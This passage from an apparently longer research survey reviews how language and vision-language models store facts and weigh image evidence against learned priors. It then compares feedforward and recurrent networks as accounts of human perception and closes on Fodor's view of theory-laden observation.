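Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) raise a broader objection in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* Using Dai and colleagues' method on BERT, they found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". They argue that a method that finds grammar as easily as facts doesn't show that neurons hold facts in particular. They also proposed two tests of whether an edit changes a fact. After an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should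 also name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. An edit about what treats "a toothache" should also apply to "tooth pain". Edits made with ROME failed both tests, and Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use, which they do not count as knowledge.

Whether such patterns count as knowledge depends partly on the definition. In this report, a learned link from "Ireland" to "Dublin" counts as background knowledge because it affects the answer and does not come from the prompt, even if it works in only one direction. A printed phone book also works in one direction, since it is useful for finding a number from a name but almost useless for finding a name from a number.

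The failed tests may also reflect the limits of the edits more than what the model learned in training. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME edits a fact in only one direction at a time, so changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse takes two separate edits. A model could have learned a fact as many separate links, covering both directions and several wordings, and an edit that changes one link would leave the others in place.

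## What happens when stored knowledge contradicts the image?

A model that has learned that strawberries are red can usually give the right colour from either the picture or its weights. A picture of a blue strawberry shows which one it used, because the model will answer "blue" if it relied on the image and "red" if it relied on its training. Researchers use pictures like this to study vision-language models, the networks that let chatbots answer questions about images.

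### How a vision-language model joins image and text

Most vision-language models consist of a language model with a vision network attached. The vision network, often a version of CLIP, turns each patch of the image into a vector. A small network called a projector then converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted vectors and the words of the question as one sequence, so its attention heads can copy information from image positions to text positions. It predicts the next word from the residual stream at the last position, called the answer position here.

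When an image shows a blue strawberry, the color information enters the model at the image positions. The association between strawberries and red is stored in the weights, probably mostly in the MLP layers. The model has to combine the two into a single score for each word before the output.

### Heads that favour the image or the stored fact

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called WHOOPS-AHA! from 500 synthetic images of implausible scenes, including a wolf howling at the sun. For each image, the language model GPT-4o wrote an unfinished sentence, such as "The wolf is howling at the", and listed words that fit common knowledge ("moon") and words that fit the image ("sun"). The researchers tested LLaVA-NeXT 7B and Gemma 3 12B, keeping only the sentences for which each model preferred a common-knowledge word when it had no image (436 for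 LLaVA-NeXT and 432 for Gemma).

Without the image, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78 per cent. With it, "moon" fell to 17 per cent and "sun" rose to 26 per cent. Across all the sentences, the common-knowledge word still scored higher 27 per cent of the time in LLaVA-NeXT and 24 per cent in Gemma.

To find the components responsible, Ortu and colleagues converted each component's output at the answer position into word scores, much as Geva and colleagues did with MLP values. In LLaVA-NeXT, MLP layers tended to raise the score of the common-knowledge word, while attention layers tended to raise the score of the word that fitted the image. These effects were strongest near the end of the network. They then picked the 20 attention heads that most favoured each kind of word. The image-favouring heads directed 61 per cent of their attention to the image, compared with 29 per cent for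 the knowledge-favouring heads and 22 per cent for the average head.

This method ignores what later layers do with a head's output, so the researchers also changed the heads' attention. They multiplied image-favouring heads' attention to the image by $1 - \lambda$ and knowledge-favouring heads' attention to the text by $1 + \lambda$. In LLaVA-NeXT, a positive $\lambda$ raised the share of common-knowledge answers from 27 to as much as 74 per cent, and a negative $\lambda$ lowered it to 16 per cent. In Gemma, the share reached 83 per cent. The same change to 100 random heads had little effect.

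The image-favouring heads also indicate which part of a picture affects the model's answer. Removing the patches that these heads attended to most raised LLaVA-NeXT's share of common-knowledge answers to about 80 per cent, while removing the same number of random patches changed it only slightly.

### Asking what colour things usually are

In WHOOPS-AHA!, the sentence does not make clear whether the model should describe the picture or the world in general. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) made this explicit in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. They asked two questions about each of 469 digitally recoloured pictures of everyday objects, such as "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" For a blue strawberry, the right answers are "blue" and "red".

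The five models tested were 86 to 96 per cent accurate when the question was about the picture, or when the object had its normal colour. Accuracy fell sharply when the object was recoloured and the question was about its usual colour.

| Model | Usual colour, normal picture (%) | Usual colour, recoloured picture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 95.1 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.7 | 55.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.7 | 21.7 |
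| PaliGemma 3B | 91.7 | 32.4 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 93.0 | 44.6 |

The models had learned the usual colours, since they gave those colours for normal pictures and sometimes for recoloured ones. Most of their errors came from reporting the colour in the picture instead of the usual one.

Lietzow and colleagues investigated how a model can still give the usual colour when shown a recoloured picture. They kept the picture the same and patched activations at the answer position between the "here" run and the "usually" run. Between 2.5 and 4.8 per cent of heads stood out, mostly in the second half of the network. Some of these pushed the answer towards that of the run their activation came from. The researchers ablated this group, which contained 8 to 24 heads depending on the model.

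| Model | Pictures used | "Usually" answers flipped (%) | "Here" answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 73 | 84.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 212 | 68.4 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 80 | 75.0 | 7.5 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 121 | 95.9 | 0.8 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 177 | 88.7 | 1.7 |

Without these heads, the models mostly answered "blue" to both questions. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that a model answers from the image by default, and answers from stored knowledge only when a small set of heads overrides that default. The pattern also held on a small set of WHOOPS images, where ablating these heads flipped 38 to 59 per cent of knowledge-based answers and 4 to 14 per cent of image-based ones. The difference was significant in four of the five models.

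Ablating MLP layers flipped 11 to 74 per cent of "usually" answers and at most 1.4 per cent of "here" answers. Ablating the heads had a stronger effect in every model. This doesn't contradict the idea that MLP layers store facts, because Lietzow and colleagues intervened only at the answer position, while Meng and colleagues traced the recall of facts mainly to an earlier position, the last token of the subject's name.

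### Instruction or knowledge?

The two questions differ mainly in whether they ask about "here" or "usually". The heads that stand out may therefore carry the instruction to give the usual colour rather than the colour itself. If ablating these heads removes the effect of "usually", the model has only a question about colour and a picture of something blue, so it would naturally answer "blue". Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that their result may partly reflect how the models process the two prompts.

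A further check used the same question with both the normal and the recoloured picture, to select heads that respond to the colour in the image. In three of the five models, ablating these heads flipped more "here" answers than "usually" answers, the reverse of the earlier result. In Qwen2.5-VL 3B, for example, it flipped 40.6 per cent of "here" answers and only 1.4 per cent of "usually" answers. In the two PaliGemma models, it still flipped more "usually" answers.

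Lietzow and colleagues stress that 40.6 per cent is well below the 68 to 96 per cent in their main test. Image-based answers seem harder to disrupt, but the size of the difference, and in some models even its direction, depends on how researchers select the heads.

### Image clarity and the strength of the prior

The opposite error is also common. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) gives the example of a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder. When asked what is on the pirate's shoulder, a model may answer "parrot".

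They studied this error in eleven open models with eight different architectures. Llama 3.2, for example, keeps the image out of the word sequence and gives the language model access to it through extra attention layers. For each item, they measured the margin

$$m = \text{score of the image-based answer} - \text{score of the prior-based answer}$$

where the scores are the model's outputs before softmax. The same measurement without the image shows how strong the prior is. They kept an item only if the model preferred the prior-based answer when it had no image. Between 391 and 425 of the 500 WHOOPS-AHA! items met this condition, depending on the model. Once the models had the image, they gave the image-based answer for 64 to 82 per cent of those items.

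Vankadaru and DuTell then blurred the images or added noise, and fitted the equation

$$\log \frac{P(\text{image-based answer})}{P(\text{prior-based answer})} = a \log \tau - b\pi + c$$

Here $\pi$ is the strength of the prior compared with a typical item, and $\tau$ is the clarity of the image, which is 1 for an unaltered image and $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ after a blur of radius $\sigma$.

For the model LLaVA-1.5, $a$ is 0.31 and $b$ is 0.22. Suppose it gives the image-based answer 75 per cent of the time for clear images and typical priors. The equation then predicts these rates:

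| | Typical prior (%) | Prior stronger by 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 75 | 66 |
| Blur of radius 8 | 45 | 35 |

Blurring multiplies the odds of an image-based answer by 0.27 in both columns, so the two cues add in log-odds. A single unit combines evidence with a prior by a rule of the same form. In most of the fits, the effect of blur did not depend on how strong the prior was.

Both weights were clearly above zero in all eleven models except Gemma 3, where the effect of the prior was uncertain. In three LLaVA models, the researchers also strengthened or weakened the prior by adding a phrase before the statement, and the answers shifted as predicted.

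Psychologists call this kind of weighing cue combination. When people judge something by both sight and touch, for example, they rely more on the more reliable sense. Vankadaru and DuTell did not test whether the models' weights are optimal. A small $b$ does not by itself mean that a model underuses its prior. The equation is fitted across hundreds of images, and the more these vary in how strongly they support the image-based answer, the less the prior alone can predict.

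The two cues together explain only 3 to 10 per cent of the variation in which answer a model gives, so although the tendencies are reliable, they are little help in predicting a particular answer.

The effect of blur also depends on whether the experimenter applies it before or after the model resizes the image. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to 336 pixels across, which removes most of the blur from a large image. When the researchers blurred the full-size images, the weight on clarity was only 0.06. An experimenter who overlooks the resizing could wrongly conclude that clarity doesn't matter.

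### From the object to the answer

The object that contradicts the prior matters more than the rest of the image. In LLaVA-1.5, turning that object grey lowered the margin by 0.47, compared with 0.09 for turning everything else grey and 0.03 for a region of the same size elsewhere. Editing the object had a larger effect than editing the rest in ten of the eleven models. In Gemma 3, the object had the larger effect with blur and noise, but not clearly with greying.

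Restoring only the object in a heavily blurred image raised the share of image-based answers by 10 to 35 percentage points in the nine models tested. But sharpening the object in a clear image did not raise this share, and cropping the image to the object usually lowered it. Lack of detail is therefore not the main reason models give answers based on prior knowledge for clear images.

Vankadaru and DuTell ran each model on a colour image and on a grey copy, which lowers the margin. To trace the object's influence through the network, they then patched activations from the grey run into the colour run, a few layers at a time. The table shows the share of the drop in the margin that patching reproduced in LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers.

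| Layers | Patching the image positions (%) | Patching the answer position (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 100 | 0 |
| 12–15 | 92 | 11 |
| 16–19 | 79 | 32 |
| 20–23 | 45 | 71 |
| 28–31 | 7 | 98 |

The two columns have to cross somewhere, because the evidence starts at the image positions and the model produces its answer at the last position, so the useful finding is the depth at which they cross. In all eleven models, this was between 53 and 74 per cent of the way through the network. The crossing came slightly earlier when the researchers used a blurred copy, and later when they used a different picture of the same scene.

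Vankadaru and DuTell also selected the 20 heads that most directly raised the image-based answer. Ablating them switched 4 to 25 per cent of image-based answers to prior-based ones in seven of the eight architectures, compared with at most 6.5 per cent for random heads. This selection method failed in Gemma 3, but another method found heads with an effect.

Amplifying the heads was less effective. Tripling each head's deviation from its average output corrected 12 to 33 per cent of the answers based on prior knowledge on WHOOPS-AHA! items. On ViLP, another set of questions with unusual pictures, amplifying the same heads worked better than amplifying random ones in only five of nine models. Amplification also made some correct answers wrong.

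Ortu and colleagues argued that the image-favouring heads are specific to conflicts, because suppressing these heads' attention to the image did not affect accuracy on POPE, a test with yes-or-no questions about which objects are present. But Vankadaru and DuTell found that ablating the heads they studied lowered the margin by a similar amount whether the image agreed with the prior or contradicted it. Both results may hold if these heads help the model name what is in the picture, which matters less when the answer is only "yes" or "no". Vankadaru and DuTell's test is more informative because it used the same kind of question with and without a conflict.

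### Frontier models

Vankadaru and DuTell ran part of the experiment on three commercial models in November 2026, using about 300 WHOOPS-AHA! items per model. The table shows how often the models gave the image-based answer. For the last two columns, the researchers cropped 41 to 58 images either to the contradicting object or to another region of equal size.

| Model | Clear image (%) | Strong blur (%) | Strong noise (%) | Cropped to the object (%) | Cropped elsewhere (%) |
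|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.1 | 76.1 | 79.3 | 83 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.0 | 84.2 | 87.9 | 91 | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.1 | 90.8 | 92.4 | 90 | 51 |

The three commercial models followed clear images more often than the open models did, but they still gave the answer based on prior knowledge in 5 to 10 per cent of cases. Blur and noise clearly lowered performance in all three. These drops can't be compared directly with those in the open models, because the commercial models received larger images, which lose less detail from the same blur.

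The evidence that a stronger prior makes an error more likely is weaker for the commercial models. Not all of them provided the scores needed to measure their own priors, so the researchers used the average prior of the open models. The effect was clearly above zero only in GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers also excluded about a tenth of replies to clear images because they matched neither list of answers. Nobody outside the companies can patch these models, so it is unknown whether visual evidence takes the same route through them.

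### Why the studies seem to disagree

Lietzow and colleagues describe vision as the default, while Vankadaru and DuTell study how the prior overrides the image. Their accounts differ partly because their prompts differ. When Lietzow and colleagues ask about the usual colour of a strawberry, "red" is correct even if the image shows another colour. A question about what is on the pirate's shoulder should instead be answered from the image. The same model can wrongly follow the image on the first kind of question and wrongly follow the prior on the second.

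How often a model answers from the image also depends on the images used. Vankadaru and DuTell tested the same models on several datasets, always with prompts that should be answered from the image. The table gives the percentage of image-based answers.

| Model | Recoloured objects (%) | WHOOPS-AHA! (%) | ViLP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 98.3 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.1 | 80.6 | 71.6 |
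| LFM2-VL 3B | 97.4 | 77.1 | 55.1 |
| Idefics2 8B | 95.6 | 81.6 | 49.9 |
| Fuyu 8B | 96.0 | 67.5 | 47.3 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 97.8 | 78.7 | 39.7 |
| Emu3 | 96.3 | 64.1 | 24.1 |

With recoloured objects, which Lietzow and colleagues used for their main experiment, the image almost always determines the answer. On ViLP, four of these seven models gave the prior-based answer at least half the time. "Vision by default" is therefore a good description of how models handle recoloured objects, but not every conflict.

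The studies also selected their items differently. Lietzow and colleagues ran their ablations only on pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly, between 16 and 45 per cent of the total. For Qwen2.5-VL 3B, these were the 73 pictures for which it gave the usual colour despite the image. Vankadaru and DuTell kept every item for which the model preferred the prior-based answer without an image, regardless of its answer with one.

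Finally, the two teams ablated different heads. Lietzow and colleagues removed heads that help a model give the usual colour, which moved the answers towards the image. When Vankadaru and DuTell removed heads that support the image-based answer, the answers moved towards the prior. These results are compatible because a model can contain both kinds of head.

### A failure of perception or of report?

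When a model answers "parrot" for a picture of an eagle, it may have failed to recognise the eagle, or its activations may represent the eagle even though its answer does not reflect it. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) supports the second explanation, finding that models' activations clearly contain the visual information even when the answer follows stored knowledge.

A probe can find information that later layers ignore, so its findings alone do not show that the model uses the information. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026), which examines how vision-language models handle spatial relations, therefore adds tests that remove the visual input. Vankadaru and DuTell adopted one of these controls and replaced the picture with a blank grey one. In three LLaVA models, 90 to 99 per cent of the image-based answers disappeared, so these answers depended on the picture.

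Vankadaru and DuTell used patching to compare conflicts that ended in a prior-based answer with those that ended in an image-based one. They found no detectable difference in the depth at which evidence from the image reached the answer position. They included only items where greying the image noticeably changed the margin, so for those items at least, the evidence from the image affected the scores even when it was too weak to change the answer.

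Better prompts can also bring out abilities that a model already has. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) put worked examples in the prompt to encourage models to rely on the image. Accuracy on pictures that contradict the prior rose by 27.2 points in Qwen3-VL 235B and 15.1 points in the 32B version. It hardly changed on ordinary pictures, so the models had not simply learned to give unusual answers. The examples did not change the weights, so the models must already have been able to extract much of the relevant information.

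Adding examples to the prompt, which changes neither the image nor the weights, worked better in Wang and colleagues' tests than amplifying heads did in Vankadaru and DuTell's, although the models and tasks were different. This qualifies Vankadaru and DuTell's conclusion that a correction will probably have to act inside the model. They drew that conclusion because editing a clear image did not help.

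Some errors begin with perception. Blurring an image or shrinking the object removes visual evidence, and models then answer from prior knowledge more often. Other errors have little to do with knowledge about objects. On NaturalBench, a set of yes-or-no questions about real photographs, three LLaVA models were 22 to 37 percentage points less accurate when the photograph contradicted the answer they gave without it. That answer mostly reflected a general tendency to say "yes" or "no", and greying out the relevant object had no more effect than greying out everything else.

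For clear images, "failure of report" is closer to the evidence than "failure of perception", but it can suggest that the model first chooses "eagle" and then says something else. The additive results fit a simpler account, in which the image and the prior both contribute to the scores and the model gives the answer with the higher total. Lietzow and colleagues' strawberry errors are different. The models could name both the colour in the picture and the usual colour, but often gave the one the question didn't ask for, and better vision alone would not fix that.

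## How much can learned knowledge do for perception without feedback?

When a vision-language model answers a question about an image, it combines visual evidence with stored knowledge in a single pass. In human vision, signals from the eye travel through a series of visual areas, but most connections between those areas run both ways. As van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) explain in *Going in circles is the way forward*, interrupting the feedback signals at the right moment can disturb what people see.

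A network is called recurrent if it has lateral connections, which feed a layer's output back into the same layer, or feedback connections, which carry a later layer's output to an earlier one. If people rely on feedback to apply their expectations to what they see, a feedforward network may lack something that training cannot supply.

### Perception as inference

Many theories of perception, going back to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century, hold that the brain infers what is in the world by combining sensory signals with prior expectations. One influential version is predictive coding, in which each layer sends the layer below a prediction of its activity, and the layer below sends back the prediction error. The network keeps adjusting its activations to shrink these errors.

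Take the earlier example of estimating a single number, where the senses indicate a value $m$ with variance $\sigma_r^2$ and the observer expects a value near $\mu_s$ with variance $\sigma_s^2$. At each step, the network updates its estimate $\hat{s}$:

$$\hat{s} \leftarrow \hat{s} + \kappa\left[\frac{m - \hat{s}}{\sigma_r^2} - \frac{\hat{s} - \mu_s}{\sigma_s^2}\right]$$

The first term pulls the estimate towards the evidence, the second pulls it towards the expectation, and $\kappa$ is the step size. If $m$ is 6, $\mu_s$ is 0, both variances are 5 and $\kappa$ is 1, an estimate that starts at 0 moves to 1.2, 1.92 and 2.35, and eventually settles at 3, which is the best estimate.

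This procedure is called iterative inference, and it takes time. Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Predictive Coding*, point out that people can recognise many things within about 150 milliseconds, which leaves little time for signals to go back and forth.

Amortised inference is faster. During training, the network learns a function that maps the input directly to the answer, and it can then reuse that function for every new input. In the example, the function is $\hat{s} = m/2$, which gives 3 in one step. Training has already built the expectation that the number will be near zero into the weight of one half, so no signal has to carry it. The small networks that Quax and colleagues trained to estimate numbers worked in much the same way.

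The drawback is that the learned function does not adjust when expectations change. If the observer now has reason to expect a value near 4, iterative inference only has to replace $\mu_s$, and its estimate settles at 5, while the learned function still gives 3. The learned function may also be less accurate in general, because one function has to handle every input. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the amortisation gap.

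Feedforward networks can use context that is part of their input, as they clearly do with the background of a photograph. Tschantz and colleagues write that amortised inference cannot take context into account, but this is true only of context that the network does not receive.

Their own model combines the two methods. A forward pass produces a first guess, feedback refines it, and the forward pass learns to predict the refined result. On handwritten digits, the forward pass learned more slowly than the full model but eventually matched its accuracy. The model also needed fewer rounds of refinement for familiar images than for new ones. Handwritten digits are an easy test, but the result suggests that a forward pass can do much of what feedback does once the input is familiar.

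### Unrolling a recurrent network

A simple recurrent layer computes

$$h_t = f(Wx + Uh_{t-1} + b)$$

where $x$ is a fixed input and $U$ holds the weights of the loop. Starting from $h_0 = 0$, three steps give

$$h_3 = f(Wx + U f(Wx + U f(Wx + b) + b) + b)$$

Each $f$ in this expression is one layer of a feedforward network, with extra connections that bring the input to every layer. A deep enough feedforward network can compute anything that a recurrent network computes in a fixed number of steps, because one can unroll the steps into layers, as with the looped transformer.

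However, unrolling requires many more connections. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, $W$ and $U$ contain a million weights each. A network that built ten steps as separate layers would need ten copies of $W$ and nine of $U$, which makes 19 million connections instead of two million. A computer can store one set of weights for all the copies, but a brain would have to grow and maintain every connection. If the copies don't share weights, training also has to set all 19 million. That may take more examples, although large feedforward networks often generalise surprisingly well.

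Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe an experiment by Liao and Poggio in which some layers of a ResNet had to share weights, which made it equivalent to a recurrent network. This network had far fewer parameters than an ordinary ResNet but performed about as well on image recognition tests.

A recurrent network is also more flexible, because it can stop early on an easy image and keep going on a hard one. In another experiment described by van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, a recurrent network stopped as soon as it was confident enough. By changing the required confidence, the experimenters could make this one network match the accuracy of any of three feedforward networks of different sizes. It used about as much computation on average as each network it matched, so it was no more efficient.

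### The Kanizsa square

Illusory contours are a good test of whether feedback matters, because people see an edge where the image has none. In the Kanizsa square, four discs called inducers, each with a quarter cut out, sit at the corners of an imaginary square with their cuts facing inwards. People see a sharp-edged square that looks slightly brighter than its surroundings, although the space between the discs is uniform. Recordings from animals suggest that feedback to early visual areas contributes to the effect.

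In 2018, Baker and others trained the feedforward network AlexNet to classify both real and illusory rectangles as fat or thin. It succeeded, but when the researchers examined which parts of the image influenced its answers, they found that it relied on the orientation of the inducers. It could therefore classify the figure without filling in an edge, whereas people who do this task rely on the space between the inducers, where they see the illusory edges.

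Pang, O'May and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours*, tested whether feedback would change this. They trained a small network with three feedforward and three feedback layers, first to reconstruct natural photographs and then to distinguish real squares from inducers facing in random directions. In the test, they compared the Kanizsa square, which had not appeared in training, with a control figure whose inducers all faced outwards. The table shows the average probability that each network gave to "square".

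| Network | Real square | Random inducers | Inducers facing out | Inducers facing in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Feedforward, more units per layer | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| With feedback, first pass only | 0.981 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| With feedback, after 100 steps | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.201 | 0.478 |

The layers going down also produce an image, in which the network brightened or darkened the illusory square in the direction people report. The difference across the illusory edge was only about 2 per cent of the full range of brightness, compared with 30 to 60 per cent for a real square. Switching off the feedback removed the illusion. Training the network only on simple shapes, without photographs, also removed it, which suggests that the feedback has to carry knowledge about natural images.

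Feedback also raised the probability for the control figure to 0.201, so its effect on the answers is smaller than 0.478 would imply. The feedforward scores are also hard to interpret. Those networks had learned to classify inducers as "not a square", which is literally correct for the Kanizsa figure, and a person who sees the illusion could give the same answer. The networks also produced no image that could be checked for an edge.

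Pang and colleagues showed that feedback can produce illusory contours in a network whose first pass does not. Their experiment cannot show that no feedforward network can produce them. They trained their network by unrolling it for ten steps, and a feedforward network with those ten steps as its layers would give identical results.

Predictive feedback does not guarantee human-like illusions, either. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, studied PredNet, a recurrent network that predicts the next frame of a video. An earlier study had found that PredNet predicts rotation in the Rotating Snakes, a still image that people see as rotating. When Kirubeswaran and Storrs trained ten new copies on the same videos, the copies varied widely in whether they reproduced the illusion. None predicted motion in a grey version of the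 image, although people see motion in that version too.

### Filling in without feedback

Several feedforward networks show at least part of what people do with incomplete figures. Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, objected that Baker's method reveals which pixels affect an answer, while an illusory contour should appear in a network's internal representations, so they compared activations directly. In a feedforward network trained on natural images, the activations for fragments that suggested a shape resembled those for the complete shape more than the activations for disordered fragments did. Pang and colleagues reply that the similarity could come from the correctly oriented corners, even if the network represented no edge between them. Both objections are reasonable, so neither study settles whether the feedforward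 network represented the missing edge.

In a related task, a feedforward network learned to detect a line of separate dashes hidden among randomly oriented ones. Many researchers had thought this required lateral connections or feedback, because there are too many possible curves for a network to have a filter for each. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2025) tested AlexNet on images with 256 striped patches. In half of the images, 12 patches lined up to form a path. A linear probe on an untrained AlexNet never exceeded 60 per cent accuracy (chance is 50). Accuracy at the best layer rose to 68 per cent after training on ImageNet and to 94.3 per cent after further training on the task itself.

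AlexNet has no connections within a layer, so it must combine the patches over successive layers, whose units respond to larger and larger parts of the image. In the trained version, accuracy rose from 59.6 per cent at an early layer to 91.5 per cent at a late one. Its sensitivity to different curves matched people's best when the researchers trained it on gentle curves. Training on ordinary photographs had not been enough to teach AlexNet the task, so the experiment shows what the architecture can do but not how people acquire the ability. Doshi told the Kempner Institute, in *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*, that the result "doesn't mean recurrence isn't important".

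Networks can also fill in surfaces without feedback. In *Edge-based natural image reconstruction provides a unified account of many lightness illusions*, Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2026) trained feedforward autoencoders to rebuild photographs from their edges alone. These networks turn the edges into a compact representation and then into an image. To rebuild a surface, they have to infer how light or dark the surface is from the edges around it. The networks reproduced a wide range of the brightness illusions that people experience, including some that researchers had attributed to reasoning about light sources and three-dimensional scenes.

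This is strong evidence that a single pass can fill in surfaces, but the task explicitly requires it. The task also differs from the Kanizsa square, where the edge itself is missing. *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception* (2025) reports that current convolutional networks and transformers fail to detect another kind of missing edge, the boundary where two sets of parallel lines meet but don't line up. It proposes a network with feedback that does better, but that network also learns from extra information about shape, so feedback may not account for all of the improvement.

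### Depth as a substitute for recurrence

If unrolling a recurrent network turns its steps into layers, a very deep feedforward network might do some of what recurrence does in the brain, such as separating an object from its background. People seem to do this in a single feedforward sweep when a scene is simple, but to need recurrent processing when it is cluttered.

*Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation* (Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues, 2020) compared networks of 6 to 152 layers with 38 people. The images showed 27 kinds of object on a white, typical or unusual background. The participants saw each image for 32 milliseconds, followed by a scrambled picture intended to interrupt further processing. They were most accurate on white backgrounds and least accurate on unusual ones.

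All the networks also did worse with unusual backgrounds than with typical ones, but the gap was much smaller in the deepest network than in the shallowest. The 6-layer network did better with a typical background than with none, so it must have relied heavily on the surroundings. The background mattered less in the deepest networks, as it does for people when nothing interrupts their processing.

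A second experiment trained networks of 6 to 34 layers from scratch, either on whole photographs or on objects cut out from their backgrounds. The two shallowest networks reached their final accuracy sooner with the cut-outs, while the deeper ones showed no reliable difference. This suggests that the deeper networks had learned to separate objects from backgrounds to some extent.

The comparison with recurrence is less direct. Moving from CORnet-Z, a feedforward network, to CORnet-S, a recurrent one, had much the same effect as going from 6 to 18 layers. But CORnet-S is also deeper and has a different design, so recurrence may not be the cause. Adding layers to a feedforward network also adds parameters, which could themselves improve performance. Bersch and colleagues' results for 35 models also showed that depth does not completely remove the influence of backgrounds.

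### Objects that are partly hidden

In *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) argue that naming objects is only a small part of seeing them. If a golden ball rolls partly behind a blue box, people still perceive a whole ball, and they continue to represent it even if it disappears completely. Peters and Kriegeskorte argue that feedforward networks remain "tethered" to the current image and have no concept of a lasting object. They also cite experiments in which people take time to complete a partly hidden shape, which suggests that the brain uses recurrent processing to do so.

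Results from newer vision transformers weaken the part of this argument about incomplete shapes. *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden patches of photographs. An encoder processes the visible patches and a decoder fills in the rest, in one pass.

In one test, the researchers hid a dot in a symmetrical pattern and moved its visible counterpart on the other side. The dot in the model's reconstruction moved too, even though everything next to the gap stayed the same. In another test, rotating distant pieces of an outline changed how the model filled in a missing piece. The model's completions therefore depended on more than the nearest edges. Attention makes this possible by copying information between distant patches. Lateral connections in a recurrent network could do the same,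 but attention does it only a fixed number of times.

Li and colleagues then trained two copies of the model further, one on 100,000 photographs and the other on versions that kept some of the texture and coarse form but scrambled the overall structure. They tested both on a cross with one arm hidden. Extending the nearest edge would leave a straight side, while completing the cross by symmetry would restore the arm. The table shows how far the reconstructions were from each possibility. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

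| Further training | Distance from straight side | Distance from symmetrical cross |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.269 | 0.073 |
| Scrambled versions | 0.007 | 0.247 |

The model trained on photographs restored the arm, and the one trained on scrambled versions of them usually didn't. On Kanizsa figures with straight and curved sides, where a score of 1 means a perfect match to the expected edges, the first model scored 0.516 and the second 0.263. There was only one model of each kind, so chance differences in training could have contributed to the gap.

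These results show that a single pass can use learned knowledge about whole shapes to complete a hidden part. They are weaker evidence about illusory contours, because the task is closer to completing the ball behind the box. The input marks which patches are hidden, and the model has to fill them in, whereas a person looking at a Kanizsa square can see that the space between the inducers is blank and still perceives an edge there.

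### What happened a moment ago

The other part of Peters and Kriegeskorte's argument is about time, and better completion of still images does not answer it. Once the ball has rolled completely behind the box, the image shows only the box. A feedforward network that receives one frame at a time must compute the same activations for this image as for one with no ball behind the box, because the two inputs are identical.

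Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte distinguish between fixed expectations, such as that light usually comes from above, and temporary ones. For example, someone who rings the doorbell at their mother's house expects her to answer. Suppose the visitor catches a blurred glimpse of a face, and this glimpse is five times as likely if the person is their mother as if it is someone else. If the odds of meeting her on a random street are 1 to 1,000, the glimpse raises the probability that it is her to only 0.005. If the odds at her door are 20 to 1, the same glimpse raises it to 0.99. A feedforward network can store either set of odds in its weights, but it cannot switch between them unless its input indicates which applies.

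A recurrent network can do this by carrying information forward. The ideal rule, known as a Bayes filter, is

$$P(s_t \mid x_{1:t}) \propto P(x_t \mid s_t) \sum_{s_{t-1}} P(s_t \mid s_{t-1})\, P(s_{t-1} \mid x_{1:t-1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $x_{1:t}$ is everything observed so far. The sum turns the previous conclusion into a new prior, and the first term updates that prior with the latest image. The prior still includes the ball when it is out of sight.

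A feedforward network can approximate this rule if it receives the earlier observations in its input. Quax and colleagues supplied a cue to shift their network's prior, and a video transformer can receive several frames at once. Each pass starts afresh, so the network can use only as much of the past as its input contains. If it receives the last 16 frames and the ball stays behind the box for 20, the final pass has no evidence that there was ever a ball, unless the input also includes something from an earlier pass, such as a written note.

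## Does learning make perception depend on what the perceiver believes?

Someone who rings the bell at their mother's house has a belief about who will open the door. That belief might change how the face at the door looks to them, or only whose face they take it to be. The difference matters to philosophers of science because scientists rely on observation to settle disputes. If theories changed what scientists saw, supporters of rival theories could watch the same experiment and see different results.

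### A perceptual system closed to beliefs

In *Observation Reconsidered*, Fodor (1984) accepts that perception involves inference. Many scenes could produce the same pattern of light on the retina, so the visual system needs assumptions to choose between them. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, and others had concluded that what people see depends on their theories. Fodor objects that this follows only if the visual system can draw on whatever the perceiver believes, and the evidence suggests that it can't.

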